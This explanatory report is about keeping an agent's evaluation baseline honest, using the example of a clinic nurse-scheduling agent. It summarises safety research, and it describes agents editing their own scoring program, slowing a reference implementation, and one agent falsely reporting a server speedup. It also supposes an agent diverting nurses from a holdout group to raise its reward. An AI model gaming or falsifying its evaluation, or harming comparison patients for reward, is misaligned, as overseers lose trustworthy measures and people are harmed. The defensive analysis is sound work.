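A distant third group can show whether the agent has affected the holdout, as the 0% areas did in the French job-counselling trial. Suppose the holdout and the distant group would each have 19 admissions per 100 without the agent. If the agent takes the holdout's nurses, the holdout's admissions rise to 20.5 and the distant group's stay at 19. If a bad winter raises admissions instead, both groups have 20.5. In the first case, the corrected estimate of the agent's impact on its own patients is 19 − 17 = 2 admissions per 100.

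Detecting a gap of 1.5 takes about 13,800 patients in each of the two groups, under the same assumptions that gave 7,060 for the main effect. The service would also have to wait for the admissions to happen. Visits to holdout patients would fall much sooner, so a weekly count of visits is a better warning sign. Comparison with a distant group cannot detect a change that also affects that group, such as doctors everywhere giving up their phone calls.

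A gap between the holdout and the distant group shows that something went wrong but not why. A hospital near the holdout clinics may have changed its admission rules. The agent may have taken nurses because its own patients needed them, or because more admissions in the holdout raised its reward. Booking records would help separate these explanations by showing whether the agent preferred the holdout's nurses to equally good ones elsewhere.

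The service could test the effect of the reward by randomising it across regions. In some regions, the reward would depend only on admissions among the agent's own patients, and in others on the gap between their admissions and those of holdout patients. If holdout patients lost more visits in the second set of regions, the reward would be the cause. The agent still might not have planned this, since selection can favour harmful versions without any plan. A few weeks of data on visits should be enough, and the service should not knowingly run such a test for two years.

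### Removing the reward for one kind of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the agent learns from instead of protecting the comparison group. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed under some default action. If holdout admissions are the delicate part, the reward becomes:

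path-specific reward = B(ā) − Y(a)

Here a is what the agent does, ā is the default (such as leaving bookings to the old scheduler), B is the holdout's admissions, and Y is admissions among the agent's own patients. The agent still earns 1 for better care but nothing for diversion, because B no longer depends on a.

The operator can estimate B(ā) in three ways:

- Simulate the holdout under a trusted policy, here the old scheduler. A good simulation would give 19.
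- Apply a rule for how admissions usually change. A fall of 0.5 a year from 20 also gives 19.
- Keep the starting value of 20.

The estimate has to be accurate only if the service is also meant to measure impact. A service that could simulate the holdout that accurately would have little need for a real holdout.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10, but an agent trained with the person's position fixed takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path. Similarly, a scheduling agent trained this way could use nurses who became free when a clinic closed, but would gain nothing from making them free.

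Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the simulated news service where context swapping had failed. It slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its ordinary behaviour is unlikely to do harm. That condition probably fails in the nurse example, since the agent would still take nurses from the holdout whenever its own patients needed them.

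The method also requires a lot of causal knowledge. The operator has to draw a causal diagram, decide which parts are delicate, and estimate how those parts would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify the quantities needed for effects more than one step ahead, so the operator needs a simulator or further assumptions. If the diagram includes nurses but leaves out the price of temporary staff, the agent may still gain by driving up that price.

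*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, 2025) uses the same kind of diagram to limit how far ahead an agent's incentives reach. The reward for each action combines its immediate result with an overseer's approval. The paper proves that such an agent, unlike an ordinarily trained one, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In the clinics, a nurse manager would rate January's bookings in January, so extra holdout admissions in June couldn't raise the reward for those bookings. Unlike context swapping, this allows slow benefits to count, but only if the manager foresees them. If the service later keeps the version with the largest measured impact, it again selects for harm to the holdout.

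### Locking the evaluator

An agent that can edit its own score can raise it without changing any real outcome. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents did this in three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The agents could edit the files in their workspace, including the program that calculated their score. They edited that program in half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the program outside the workspace, no tampering succeeded. This protection added 25% to 31% to the median running time, mostly because the agents kept triggering new evaluations. For a control agent that made no edits, the full set of protections added only about 2%.

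The figure of one half may not generalize to other agents. The runs were split equally between two agent designs, and the rate was 50% with both language models, which would happen if one design always edited the scoring program and the other never did. The count also includes every edit to that program, regardless of the reason, and both models were small and far weaker than current ones.

Locking the score did not stop a scripted attacker from reading the test data during training. The attacker succeeded in every run until the researchers blocked that access as well. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data.

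When the score is a speedup, the reference program needs protection too. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that tried to change numerical settings shared with the reference. Such a change can speed up the new program by making it less precise, or raise its score "by slowing the reference implementation". The paper's software restores the required settings before it times the reference, and rejects programs that alter prohibited settings, the timer or the reference code. It also keeps the reference's answers in memory until the check is over, so that a new program can't reuse them. The service can't restore its holdout group in the same way, because it can't give patients back the visits they missed.

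Protecting the baseline doesn't help if the agent can falsify its own result. *InferenceBench* (2026) scores agents on how much they speed up a language-model server. In one run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reported 118 million tokens (pieces of text) a second by subverting the measurement. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the required 121.6. *SpecBench* (2026) catches some false gains by keeping a second measure private. It counts a graphics program as reward hacking if the public test shows a speedup and the private one doesn't. The health service could likewise interview a random sample of patients and never use the answers to reward the agent or to choose between versions.

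For the clinics, locking means having other people collect and analyse the data. Hospitals would record admissions, separate software would log each action and its probability, and an outside analyst would calculate the impact with code the agent can't edit. This would stop the agent from inflating its baseline by misreporting its probabilities. The service would have to pay the analyst and share confidential records. These checks would not catch nurse diversion, because the extra admissions in the holdout are real.

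The best safeguard therefore depends on which input to the baseline the agent can reach:

| Method | Exposed input | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Nurses, prices and care at the holdout clinics | Separate nurses, with a distant third group as a check |
| Difference-in-differences | The agent's own region before launch; the comparison region afterwards | Starting figures from before the agent's first pilot, and a comparison region that shares no nurses with the agent's |
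| Synthetic control | The agent's own region before launch; the donors afterwards; which regions remain untreated | Records from before any pilot, and distant donors drawn by an outsider after the two years |
| Off-policy evaluation | Outcomes of uncalled patients; the agent's own log | A log kept by separate software, and a reward based on all patients' admissions instead of the estimated impact |
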